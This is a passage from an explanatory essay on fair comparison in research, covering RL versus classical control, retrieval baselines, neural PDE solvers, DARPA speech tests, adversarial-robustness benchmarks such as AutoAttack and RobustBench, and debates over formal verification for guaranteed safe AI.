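| DDPG | RL | 63% | 0.375 m |

TD3, the most accurate controller, followed the first half of the pipeline almost perfectly, then stopped at the corner and stayed there until time ran out. Its error therefore covers only the part of the route it travelled. Song's lap times have a milder form of the same problem. Only completed laps have times, so if a method crashes on its riskiest attempts, its average leaves those attempts out.

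Feedback linearisation uses the exact equations of motion to cancel the vehicle's complicated dynamics. Its error in Chin and colleagues' table is about 60% larger than that of PPO or TRPO, although they write that it matches or exceeds the accuracy of both. Even PID, which has no model and reacts only to the size, history and rate of change of the error, did slightly better than feedback linearisation. The classical methods' strength in this test was reliability, since five of the six completed every episode without any training on the task reward.

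By Kunapuli's standard, the controllers differed in more than the control law, although the team also states that everything else was the same and that any difference in performance therefore reflects the control law itself. PPO and TRPO each optimised the task reward over 20 million steps, while the team designed or tuned five of the classical controllers by hand and trained the sixth to imitate PID. The RL policies also observed the distance and direction of the nearest rock, which none of the classical control laws use. Feedback linearisation and MPC had an advantage over the RL policies, because their model was the one that ran the simulator. The team gave MPC a small planning budget, ran each controller's training or tuning once, and used a single route, so the smaller performance gaps are weak evidence for any ranking.

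### Whether to fix the objective

Kunapuli and colleagues hold that both methods must optimise the same objective. If only one controller is trained on the measure used to compare them, part of the difference in performance comes from the objective rather than the controller, as the hand-set gains showed. The losing controller might have done as well with the winner's objective, and Zhao and colleagues found that the other method could use at least one such objective, gate progress.

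Freedom to choose an objective also creates work that doesn't appear in a table of results. A useful reward takes time to design and correct, and mistakes are easy to make. In an early version of the underwater simulation, a vehicle could get credit for progress by cutting the corner. One vehicle got credit for 9.31 metres of the route without coming within 1.86 metres of the bend. Chin and colleagues found the fault and corrected it for every controller.

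The argument for letting each method use its own objective is that low tracking error is not the goal of a race. A fixed tracking objective makes RL follow a plan that another program spent hours computing, when one of RL's advantages is that it doesn't need such a plan. In Song's first follow-up test, RL was given a tracking objective and failed in the realistic simulation, just as MPC did. Fixing gate progress as the objective instead would exclude conventional MPC solvers. Any fixed objective will suit some methods better than others, and the ability to work with an awkward but useful objective is a real merit in a method.

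The hand-tuned baseline has a similar defence. *TACO* (2025), a paper on automatic tuning for quadrotors, includes hand-set gains among its baselines because setting them by hand is closest to how engineers currently choose them. Someone deciding whether to replace an existing controller may want to know how RL compares with the one already on the drone, even though that comparison is a poor guide to how well geometric control could perform.

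Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for both the training objective that a method optimises and the final score that the judges measure. Results are comparable only if they share the final score, which is the success criterion. Ilie and colleagues found that research on skidding cars lacked a shared criterion. One team counted a car as recovered when it came to a stop, and another when it had slid at an angle of less than one degree for 100 time steps. They concluded that no two results in that field were comparable. Song and colleagues met this requirement because they judged every method by lap time and completed flights.

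The training objective must also be the same if a researcher wants to know which optimiser is better, a question on which Song's answer favoured MPC. A racing team choosing a complete system should let the objective vary. For a task such as filming along a set path, holding the objective constant and letting it vary give nearly the same comparison, because tracking is the actual goal.

But a free choice is fair only if each side can optimize for the final score with similar effort. The classical methods couldn't in the 2023 race, where an expert tuned contouring control by hand at the track. Krinner and colleagues later tuned it automatically for lap time, with help from flight data and the tunnel constraint, and RL's lead disappeared. On present evidence, RL's 2023 win owed a good deal to how far each side had developed its method by then, and less to a permanent limit on model-based control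 than Song and colleagues supposed.

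## Fields in which the cost of poor comparison was measured

The drone studies showed that comparing methods on unequal terms can reverse their ranking, but they didn't measure how much such comparisons harm a whole field. Researchers have come closer to measuring this in document retrieval and fluid simulation, where they collected years of published results and reran some of the comparisons. Their findings test the last two steps of the four-step claim, that weaker methods survive because nothing eliminates them and that the best achievable result then stops improving.

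### Ten years of search results

Information retrieval is the study of search systems, which rank documents by how well they answer a query. Researchers in the field have had shared test data since the 1990s through TREC, an annual evaluation that the US standards agency NIST runs. Each TREC collection contains documents, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant. Teams submit their systems' rankings, and the organisers score them.

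The usual score is average precision. For a query with $R$ relevant documents,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k} P(k)\, r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is 1 if the document in position $k$ is relevant and 0 if not, and $P(k)$ is the share of relevant documents among the first $k$. If a query has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, it scores $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. A system's overall score is the mean over all queries.

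Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues (2009), in *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, surveyed papers from two leading retrieval conferences, one from 1998 to 2008 and the other from 2004 to 2008. They recorded the baseline and "improved" scores in the 108 papers that reported scores on TREC collections. Scores for ordinary document search showed no clear trend. Only three papers beat the best system from the original TREC evaluation of the same collection, although their authors had the benefit of hindsight. Scores on one web-search task kept rising, so the survey could detect progress where it existed.

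Most of these papers still claimed an improvement. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plain search program scores 0.20 and a freely available one scores 0.25. One team adds synonyms to the plain program's queries and reaches 0.23. Another adds words from the top-ranked documents and also reaches 0.23. Both truthfully report a 15% improvement, but neither has shown that its idea would help the better program, which may already find the documents that the extra words would add. If every team starts from 0.20, papers keep reporting 15% improvements while the best score stays at 0.25.

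Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, was the real counterpart of the better program. It scored 0.248 on TREC's 1998 collection, higher than all but four of the results researchers had published on that collection since its release.

Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, tested whether a gain over a weak system predicts a gain over a strong one. They reordered the results of 71 search systems from TREC, using nine versions of methods meant to cover several meanings of a query. The three versions that had TREC's own list of the meanings each significantly improved at least 89% of the weak systems, but at most three of the ten strong ones. The other six didn't significantly improve any strong system, and often made strong systems worse. The strong systems still had room to improve, since a perfect reordering of their results would have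 scored much higher.

Kharazmi and colleagues also thought that readers had drawn too strong a conclusion from the 2009 survey. Its charts mixed results for short queries with those for long ones that spelled out what the searcher wanted, and the highest TREC scores usually came from long queries. When they compared only results for short queries, they found that researchers had beaten the best TREC score more than once, and that on two collections most published results beat it. Weak baselines were still common, but the claim that search had not improved at all was weaker than many papers citing the survey had assumed.

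### A record that stood for nine years

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, repeated the exercise on a single TREC collection from 2004. They took the best score from each of 109 papers from 2005 to 2018, and the highest was from 2009. RM3 is a standard method that adds words from the top-ranked documents to the query. Even with its default settings, it scored higher than the best result in 60% of the papers.

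| System on the 2004 collection | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Median short-query entry at TREC in 2004 | 0.258 |
| RM3, tuned | 0.303 |
| RM3 plus the best of five neural models | 0.315 |
| Best neural result in the survey | 0.328 |
| Best entry at TREC in 2004 | 0.333 |
| Best published result, from 2009 | 0.369 |

The team then added five neural models to the tuned RM3 system, and only one produced a significant gain. The survey used each paper's best score regardless of test conditions, so the mixing of query types that Kharazmi and colleagues found may affect it too. It is still good evidence that weaker methods survive, because reviewers kept accepting papers whose best results a standard, freely available method could beat.

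The record also stopped rising, as the last step of the claim predicts, but weak comparisons may not be the reason. Padigela and Zamani (2019), in *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking*, blamed a lack of large public data sets for the small gains in retrieval. Another possible reason is that human judges disagree about relevance, which limits how high any system can score. Kharazmi and colleagues describe a small study that found some support for this. They also describe a study in which ideal queries nearly doubled a system's score.

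The next gains came from BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large body of general text. Yang, Zhang and Lin, two of whom had also worked on the critical survey, reported what they believed was its first successful use for this kind of search in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (2019). *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (2019) then reported that BERT beat its baselines on the 2004 collection by 10% for short queries and 20% for queries written as full descriptions. These margins are over that paper's own baselines, so they don't show whether BERT passed the 2009 record. But the gains came from BERT's training on general text, and retrieval researchers had not first agreed on stronger baselines. Poor comparison wasted effort in this field, but there is little evidence that it caused the plateau.

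### Faster than a needlessly slow rival

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure and temperature vary across space and time. Numerical analysts have spent decades developing programs that solve them approximately, and machine-learning researchers now train neural networks to solve them faster. As with RL and control, one community has to choose and run a baseline that the other knows better.

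McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper that used a neural network to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed with a standard numerical method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard method. They judged each of these claims by two rules:

1. **Equal accuracy or equal time.** A standard program can run faster if the user accepts a coarser answer, so a speed comparison is fair only when both methods are equally accurate. Equivalently, researchers can compare accuracy when both methods take the same time.
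2. **An efficient rival.** The standard method must be among the best for that equation, since some methods are orders of magnitude faster than others.

Breaking the first rule, by comparing speeds at different accuracies, can make a method look faster than it is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a standard program takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.01% and 0.1 seconds to reach an error of 1%. A neural network reaches 1% in 0.5 seconds. The network is 200 times faster than the program running to 0.01% error, but five times slower than the program at the same 1% error.

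By these rules, 60 of the 76 papers (79%) used a weak baseline, two were doubtful cases and 14 made fair comparisons. Nine of the ten most cited papers were among the 60. McGreivy and Hakim also redid ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The table shows five of these new comparisons.

| Equation | Original claim for the neural network | Against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
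| Navier–Stokes | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Advection (transport by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' (simplified fluid flow) | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Poisson (often used to find pressure) | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The standard method outperformed the neural networks in seven of the ten comparisons, and the neural networks kept a real but smaller advantage in the other three. McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited papers on simple geometries, so that proportion isn't an estimate for the whole literature. But the seven results directly reverse published claims, which Kunapuli and colleagues' quadrotor study didn't do.

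The division between communities explains only part of this. McGreivy and Hakim do blame machine-learning researchers' limited knowledge of numerical methods, and numerical analysts' habit of studying the theoretical properties of algorithms instead of benchmarking them, which could explain why researchers compared their methods with inefficient ones. But they counted only 25 papers that clearly did so, so at least 35 of the 60 broke the rule about equal accuracy. Following that rule takes little expertise, because the researcher only has to run the same program at a lower resolution. They attribute these failures mostly to researchers' freedom in designing and reporting experiments, combined with the rewards for positive results.

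The study found that researchers usually mentioned a neural solver's speed when the result was good and left it out when it wasn't. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular type of neural solver, are known to be slower than standard methods at this kind of problem. In a random sample of 60 papers that used them on fluids, only 12% gave their speed relative to standard methods anywhere in the text. Of the 76 papers that claimed their solver was faster, 80% did so in the abstract.

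McGreivy and Hakim warn that such optimism can misdirect research and slow progress. They measured how misleading the literature was, but they didn't measure a slowdown, and the standard solvers still worked as well as before. Their study is stronger evidence that weaker methods survived than that the best methods stopped improving.

### A funder sets the test

In speech recognition, a funder took the choice of test away from the researchers. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the idea, which became known as the common task method, to 1985 and Allen Sears, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA. Sears wanted to measure immediately what a small budget was buying. He proposed a competition in which programs would transcribe recordings their designers had not used before. The most accurate program would win the grant, and every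 team would have to share its methods.

The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), a neutral body, prepared the tests. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes its plans to use both a shared database of recordings and live speakers. According to Koch and Peterson, the first contest was between a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from the company BBN. The statistical model used data to estimate which words were most likely to have produced a sound, and it won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won decisively.

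Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering", according to one of the BBN scientists. Two rounds of shared testing settled the matter after years of argument had failed to. The score counted correctly transcribed words regardless of how much each mattered to the meaning, but it was good enough to tell the approaches apart. Kharazmi and colleagues point out that speech researchers could then chart steady gains in accuracy over many years. Shared testing wasn't the only cause of those gains, because computers were also becoming fast enough to train statistical models.

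Later DARPA tests included a controlled condition in which all systems used the same training data and model of word sequences, so that differences in score would reflect how well each system handled sounds. Another condition measured the best performance teams could achieve. DARPA could therefore make both kinds of comparison that divided the drone researchers.

TREC also had shared data and neutral scoring, yet retrieval researchers kept publishing weak comparisons. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a problem, data split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Retrieval had versions of the first three, but researchers paid little attention to the record scores. They also kept altering the data, and Armstrong and colleagues counted 83 variants of 11 base collections. Lin (2018) contrasts this with language processing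 research, where each paper copied the previous table of results and added its own results to it. This practice would have made it hard to hide a weak baseline from reviewers.

Such a table is useful only if competitors can't choose which tests to appear in. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks AI developers now highlight serve more as flexible narrative devices than as standard measurements.

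### Faster and narrower

Koch and Peterson believe that benchmarks greatly accelerated machine learning. Before benchmarks, research groups with different ideas of intelligence had no agreed way to settle their disputes. With predictive accuracy as the single measure, researchers could compare methods without first agreeing on a theory, and funders and newcomers knew what counted as a contribution.

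They also argue that the same measure eventually produced a monoculture, with nearly all of the field's effort going into deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They searched about 90,000 papers from 14 AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms related to five approaches. The number of papers on deep learning multiplied after 2013, while the number on each of the other approaches stayed roughly flat. Because the field was growing quickly, the other approaches' share of papers fell.

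Koch and Peterson explain this by career incentives. If publication depends on beating the best score, the safest project is a small change to the method that achieved it, and other qualities receive less attention. For instance, machine-learning papers used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how much data a method needed. Tables that give accuracy without the number of examples have largely replaced these plots.

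But benchmarks alone can't have produced the monoculture. Researchers had used them for about 25 years before deep learning took over, and during that time several families of methods competed and were popular at different times. Koch and Peterson add that deep learning made better use of graphics processors and huge data sets, and that technology companies had both. Their publication counts also don't show whether researchers abandoned an approach too early or because it worked less well. They don't think anyone can say whether a monoculture is better or worse than open exploration at producing knowledge.

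### Ideas that lose on the benchmark

Rival standards may be worth keeping if a field can drop a good idea too early. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position* with an analogy from evolution. Some bones in the mammalian ear were once part of the jaw, and they could take on their new role only because they had survived in the old one. An idea may likewise become valuable only when better hardware or a new problem comes along, and until then somebody has to fund, publish and teach it. If support depends on a single score, an idea that scores badly may not last that long, but a separate community with another standard can keep it going.

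Lotfi and colleagues' main example is neural networks. In the late 1990s a rival method, the support vector machine, did better on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers turned to it. Neural networks later became the foundation of the field. Machine translation followed a similar course. Researchers had tried neural approaches by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until around 2014, partly because new methods had to compete with systems that had been tuned for years. Lotfi and colleagues also credit the separate community of computational linguists with sustaining ideas that led to the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

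These examples can also support the opposite conclusion. Neural translation eventually proved itself on benchmarks, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning and says it took striking results on a well-known benchmark to start changing minds. Statistical speech recognition also overcame experts' contempt by winning a contest. In both cases, experts would have gone on ignoring an unfashionable idea without a shared test. The computational linguists also had their own benchmarks, so their example supports having several benchmarks rather than none.

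A bigger weakness is that all these ideas eventually succeeded, and histories rarely cover the ideas that a benchmark rightly rejected. A fairer test would follow methods that scored badly in, say, 2000 to see how many later proved useful. The argument would be much weaker if very few did, or if fields with one dominant benchmark revived old ideas as often as fields with several. It would also be weaker if neural translation took off as soon as computers were fast enough, because the benchmark would not have delayed it.

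Drone racing provides a little evidence for continuing to pursue rival approaches. Anyone who treated the 2023 race as the only test could have abandoned model-based control, which matched RL's lap times about a year later.

### Three reasons for a flat score

When published scores stop rising, the field may have made no progress, made progress that its reporting hides, or improved at something the benchmark doesn't measure. Researchers can tell these apart by rerunning old and new methods under the same conditions, then measuring something besides the benchmark score.

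| Effect | Result of the rerun | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | The old record holder still wins | Possibly the 2004 TREC collection, where the 2009 record stood through 2018 |
| Progress that can't be seen | A newer method wins | Gains on short queries that the 2009 survey's charts obscured |
| Progress the benchmark ignores | Scores are level, but newer methods do better on another measure | A search system that is equally accurate but faster |

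Common terms of comparison directly solve only the problem of hidden progress. They also expose false progress, as in the fluid simulations, where claims of large speed-ups disappeared once the baseline was fair. If a field has made no progress, common terms will show this and may redirect effort, but the field still needs a better idea or better data, as retrieval did before BERT. If the progress lies outside the benchmark, enforcing the benchmark more strictly could make matters worse by drawing people away from work it doesn't measure. The remedy in that case is to add another measure, such as the amount of training data or the running time.

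More than one of these effects can occur in the same field. Of the 108 retrieval papers in the 2009 survey, eight were about efficiency and five about searching across several computers, so a lack of improvement in accuracy is weak evidence about whether those papers succeeded. Most of the others aimed at better rankings, and for them the lack of improvement is a fair criticism wherever the results are comparable.

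## Proved and tested robustness

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. Some researchers try to prove that tampering with a picture can't change its label, while others tamper with pictures to see whether the label changes. Their methods differ as much as those of control engineers and RL researchers do, but the two groups agreed on which kinds of tampering to allow, so their results concern the same quantity.

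### Two bounds on one number

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the field to two groups that independently found that an attacker can change an image too slightly for anyone to notice and still make a network mislabel it. Much of the later work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under the usual threat model, the attacker knows everything about the network and may raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers call this limit, 8/255, the radius.

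Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. For $n$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\big\{\, i : f(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\big\},$$

where $f$ is the network, $\varepsilon$ is the radius and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value. Computing $R$ exactly takes far too long for networks of useful size, so researchers approach it from both sides.

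The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates which way to nudge each colour value to increase the network's error. It takes a small step in that direction, returns any value that has passed the limit to the limit, and repeats. If the network mislabels the result, the image isn't robust, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is robust, because a better attack might still succeed. The share of images the network still labels correctly, called accuracy under attack or $A$, is therefore at least as high as $R$.

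The cheapest kind of proof, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each colour value with a range and calculates the resulting range of every later quantity in the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other, no permitted change can alter the answer. These ranges are usually too wide. For example, if $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then $x - x$ is always 0, but a method that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. A proof can therefore fail on an image that is in fact robust. Slower methods split the ranges into cases until they reach an answer or run out of time. The share of images that a method proves safe, called certified accuracy or $C$, can't be higher than $R$. Together,

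$$C \le R \le A.$$

Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. An attack fools it on 300 of these, and a verifier proves 450 of the other 600 safe. Robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, with 150 images undecided. If experimenters break 50 of the undecided images with a better attack, and theorists prove another 60 safe with a slower verifier, the range narrows to between 51% and 55%.

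In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a network that reads handwritten digits and had a proved accuracy of at least 93.32% under any attack within the tested radius. Its reported accuracy under attack was 96.38%. Their stronger attacks lowered this to 93.96%, which is 0.64 points above the proved minimum.

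The gap between proved and tested robustness can also be large. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained networks to make proofs easier. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they averaged 35.05% certified accuracy and 36.40% accuracy under attack. Another network, trained on attacked images (adversarial training), scored higher under attack, at 41.62%, but the verifier couldn't prove any of the first 500 test images safe. Neither the attack score nor the failed proofs can show whether this network is more robust than the others or much less so.

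Safe control has no such pair of bounds. A proof shows that a modelled drone obeys a hard constraint, while an experiment measures a simulated drone's average cost. These are different quantities, and often the drones are different too. A classifier, by contrast, is itself a mathematical function, so a proof applies to the same network that the experimenters attack, without anyone having to model its surroundings.

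### Which defences held up

Experimenters who shared a threat model still published inflated scores, because testing a defence with a weak attack gives a high $A$, which is a valid but useless upper bound. To fix this, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The suite needs no tuning, so a defence's inventors can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings.

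Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers that always give the same answer for the same image. All but one scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30. The one exception differed by 0.03 points. They separately tested defences that rely on randomness, and these also all scored lower than reported. The table shows four of the 49 networks, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

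| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 31.4% | 0.00% |

The apparent leader fell below the 2018 method, the original form of adversarial training. A common reason for inflated robustness scores is gradient masking, in which PGD gets no useful information from the network about which way to nudge the image. One network's output values were so large that the computer rounded most of PGD's calculated directions to zero. Dividing all the outputs by a constant left the network's answers unchanged but made PGD far more effective.

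The researchers then turned the test into a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), to identify the most promising ideas on a topic that already had more than 3,000 papers. They rerun the attacks themselves and exclude networks that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because no standard attack was reliable against them. They also accept results from anyone who finds a stronger attack. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack and to 7.4% under a longer run of one of AutoAttack's components. The software now warns users when it detects the pattern that revealed the problem in this case.

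On RobustBench, adversarial training and its refinements kept most of their reported robustness, while many rival defences did not. This is strong evidence that poor comparisons had let weak methods survive. But those comparisons came from experimenters testing their own defences, and had little to do with the split between experiment and theory.

### Progress in testing and in proof

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best AutoAttack score rose from 44% for the 2018 method to 66.6% in March 2021. In April 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached about 74% with a large network and 300 million synthetic training images. Two months later, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised that network's score from 73.71% to 75.28% by suppressing small variations in its internal signals. That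 was still the top score in the RobustBench data that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed in July 2026, and those data had no CIFAR-10 entries from after 2024.

The record should be treated with some caution because the method masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. Attacks designed around the method lowered its scores slightly, but the scores stayed well above those of the unmodified networks. Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images, a loss the leaderboard doesn't show. The record network labels 93.6% of these images correctly, while the best ordinary network manages 99.5%. Bunzel found an average gap of 12 points across the 98 robust networks on this track.

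The test has a ceiling, which may partly explain why no one has set a new record in two years, though researchers may also have run out of ideas or lost interest. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that scores would level off near 90% however much computing power researchers used. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original labels. A network marked wrong on one of these images may have given the same label a person would.

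Certified accuracy has advanced less at this radius. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared four ways of training networks for proofs, including plain IBP, which dates from 2019. They gave each method 300 automated tuning trials per test and recorded the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. At 8/255 all four methods performed about equally well, and Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress had stalled. But at 2/255 the newer methods did better than anyone had reported. *CTBENCH* (2024) had also found that the advantage of recent methods dropped significantly once researchers tuned the older ones properly.

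Methods that prove robustness can still be compared unfairly. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images instead, the results were always worse. Choosing settings on the test images left each certificate correct, but the average overstated performance on new images.

The stall is also evidence against the idea that incomparable results hold a field back, because these researchers shared a data set, a threat model and a standard network design. Fair tuning revealed hidden progress at the small radius but showed no progress at the large one, where the problem may be harder for networks of this type. De Palma notes that a different family, Lipschitz-bounded networks, is known to do better at 8/255.

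Nor do theorists and experimenters work in isolation. Training usually reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst possible loss and IBP gives an upper bound, so several recent methods train on a mixture such as

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. De Palma went further and trained provable networks to imitate the internal signals of adversarially trained ones. At 2/255 this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255 it improved ordinary accuracy but made no clear difference to certified accuracy.

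### Where the numbers still don't compare

The best tested score, 75.28%, and De Palma's certified score, 35.05%, are bounds on different networks. The inequality between certified and tested scores applies to one network at a time, with one radius and one way of measuring changes, so the difference of about 40 points between these two scores has no clear meaning.

Many proofs also measure the attacker's change differently, using the $\ell_2$ distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the colour values. The limit on each separate value is a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half its range, or all of them by about 2.3 steps out of 255. Changing every value by 8 steps, which an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255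 allows, gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids, so Amini and colleagues' 87.28% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 doesn't mean that their network is more robust than the one that scored 75.28% at 8/255.

Rankings can also change with the radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several $\ell_2$ radii, and its new method leads at all of them except 108/255, where an older method, AOL, does better. AOL has lower accuracy at the other radii and on unaltered images. A certificate at one radius also holds at any smaller radius, but not necessarily at a larger one.

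Some certificates are also only probably correct. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses this method alongside absolute proofs at 8/255. The certified radius is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p$ is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a radius of 0.25 requires $p$ to be at least 84%. The study used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error in each estimate. Over 10,000 test images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average. RobustBench excludes networks that make random choices, so a smoothed classifier has no place on its leaderboard.

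Training data also differ. RobustBench marks entries that use extra data because such data give a clear advantage. Its 2021 listing, however, classed the third-placed entry as using no extra data, with a note that it had trained on additional synthetic images. *LipNeXt* reports results with and without generated data separately.

Someone who wants to use a certificate may care most about how much computation it takes. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how much any change to the input can alter the output. If the correct label's score leads by a margin $M$ and the limit is $L$, no change smaller than $M/(L\sqrt{2})$ in $\ell_2$ distance can alter the answer. The network produces $M$ whenever it labels an image, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. Smoothing needs thousands of passes through the network, and Kaulen and colleagues allowed their verifier up to 1,000 seconds per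 image. Verifying the networks from one training method took 1,311 hours. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the comparison of methods unchanged, but 100 seconds per image is still far too slow for a car's camera.

The shared threat model is also open to question. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack changes images so much at the 8/255 limit that simple detection software catches nearly all of them. Croce and colleagues accept that resisting small changes is necessary but not sufficient for safety. An attacker can exceed the limit by rotating a picture or putting a sticker on a road sign. The two camps got comparable numbers by agreeing on a narrow question, which may not be the one that matters in practice.

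### Proofs that depend on a model of the world

Some researchers want proofs about much larger systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a family of methods with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a delivery drone, the specification might be that the drone never comes within two metres of a person. The world model would cover the drone's motion, the wind and how people move.

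Critics focus on the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong and how. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades. He thinks people should be extremely sceptical of claims that proofs will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. One of his reasons is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules.

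The proposal already addresses part of this. The world model only has to be detailed enough for the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of caution. If the wind at a site rarely exceeds 10 metres per second, the model could allow for any wind up to 20, so that the guarantee holds across that range without a wind forecast.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a defender of formal verification replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. The same commenter said that the fundamental laws of everyday physics are known. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers both Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. Supporters commenting on that post called formal verification critically important and blamed decades of software failures on hostility to it.

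Research on image classifiers gives some support to the point about design. De Palma's verifier could prove about a third of test images safe for networks trained to be verifiable, and none of those it tried for the network trained only against attacks. But the verifiable networks labelled just 55% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78% for the other. The method is also hard to extend to the transformers behind modern language models. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified against input changes comparable in size to those certified for older image networks.

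The reply about physics is weaker. An engineer who knows the laws that govern atoms still can't use them to predict what a pedestrian will do next, because a model precise enough to do so would be impossible to run. Caution helps only with dangers the modeller has thought of. A generous allowance for wind, for example, doesn't protect a drone from a ball thrown by a child.

The disagreement becomes clearer with a simple inequality. Let $\delta$ be the proved limit on the chance of harm while the world behaves as the model allows, and let $\eta$ be the chance that it doesn't. Then

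$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \delta + \eta.$$

If the proof gives $\delta$ as one in a million but $\eta$ is 1%, the total risk is still about 1%, and a better proof won't noticeably reduce it. Hatfield-Dodds in effect objects that most of the risk is in $\eta$, which the verifier can't calculate. Defenders can reply that a cautious model makes $\eta$ small, but they need evidence from outside the proof to show it.

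For a narrow system, tests and proofs could bound the same agreed quantity, such as the chance that a drone comes within two metres of a person on a delivery in a particular warehouse. If 3,000 test deliveries pass without an incident, the chance is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided the tests resemble ordinary use. A proof might give a much lower figure, but only with a defensible value for $\eta$. Experimenters could help supply this value by searching for conditions that violate the world model, much as AutoAttack searches for inputs that a network misclassifies. A single gust above the model's limit would show that the guarantee doesn't cover that warehouse.

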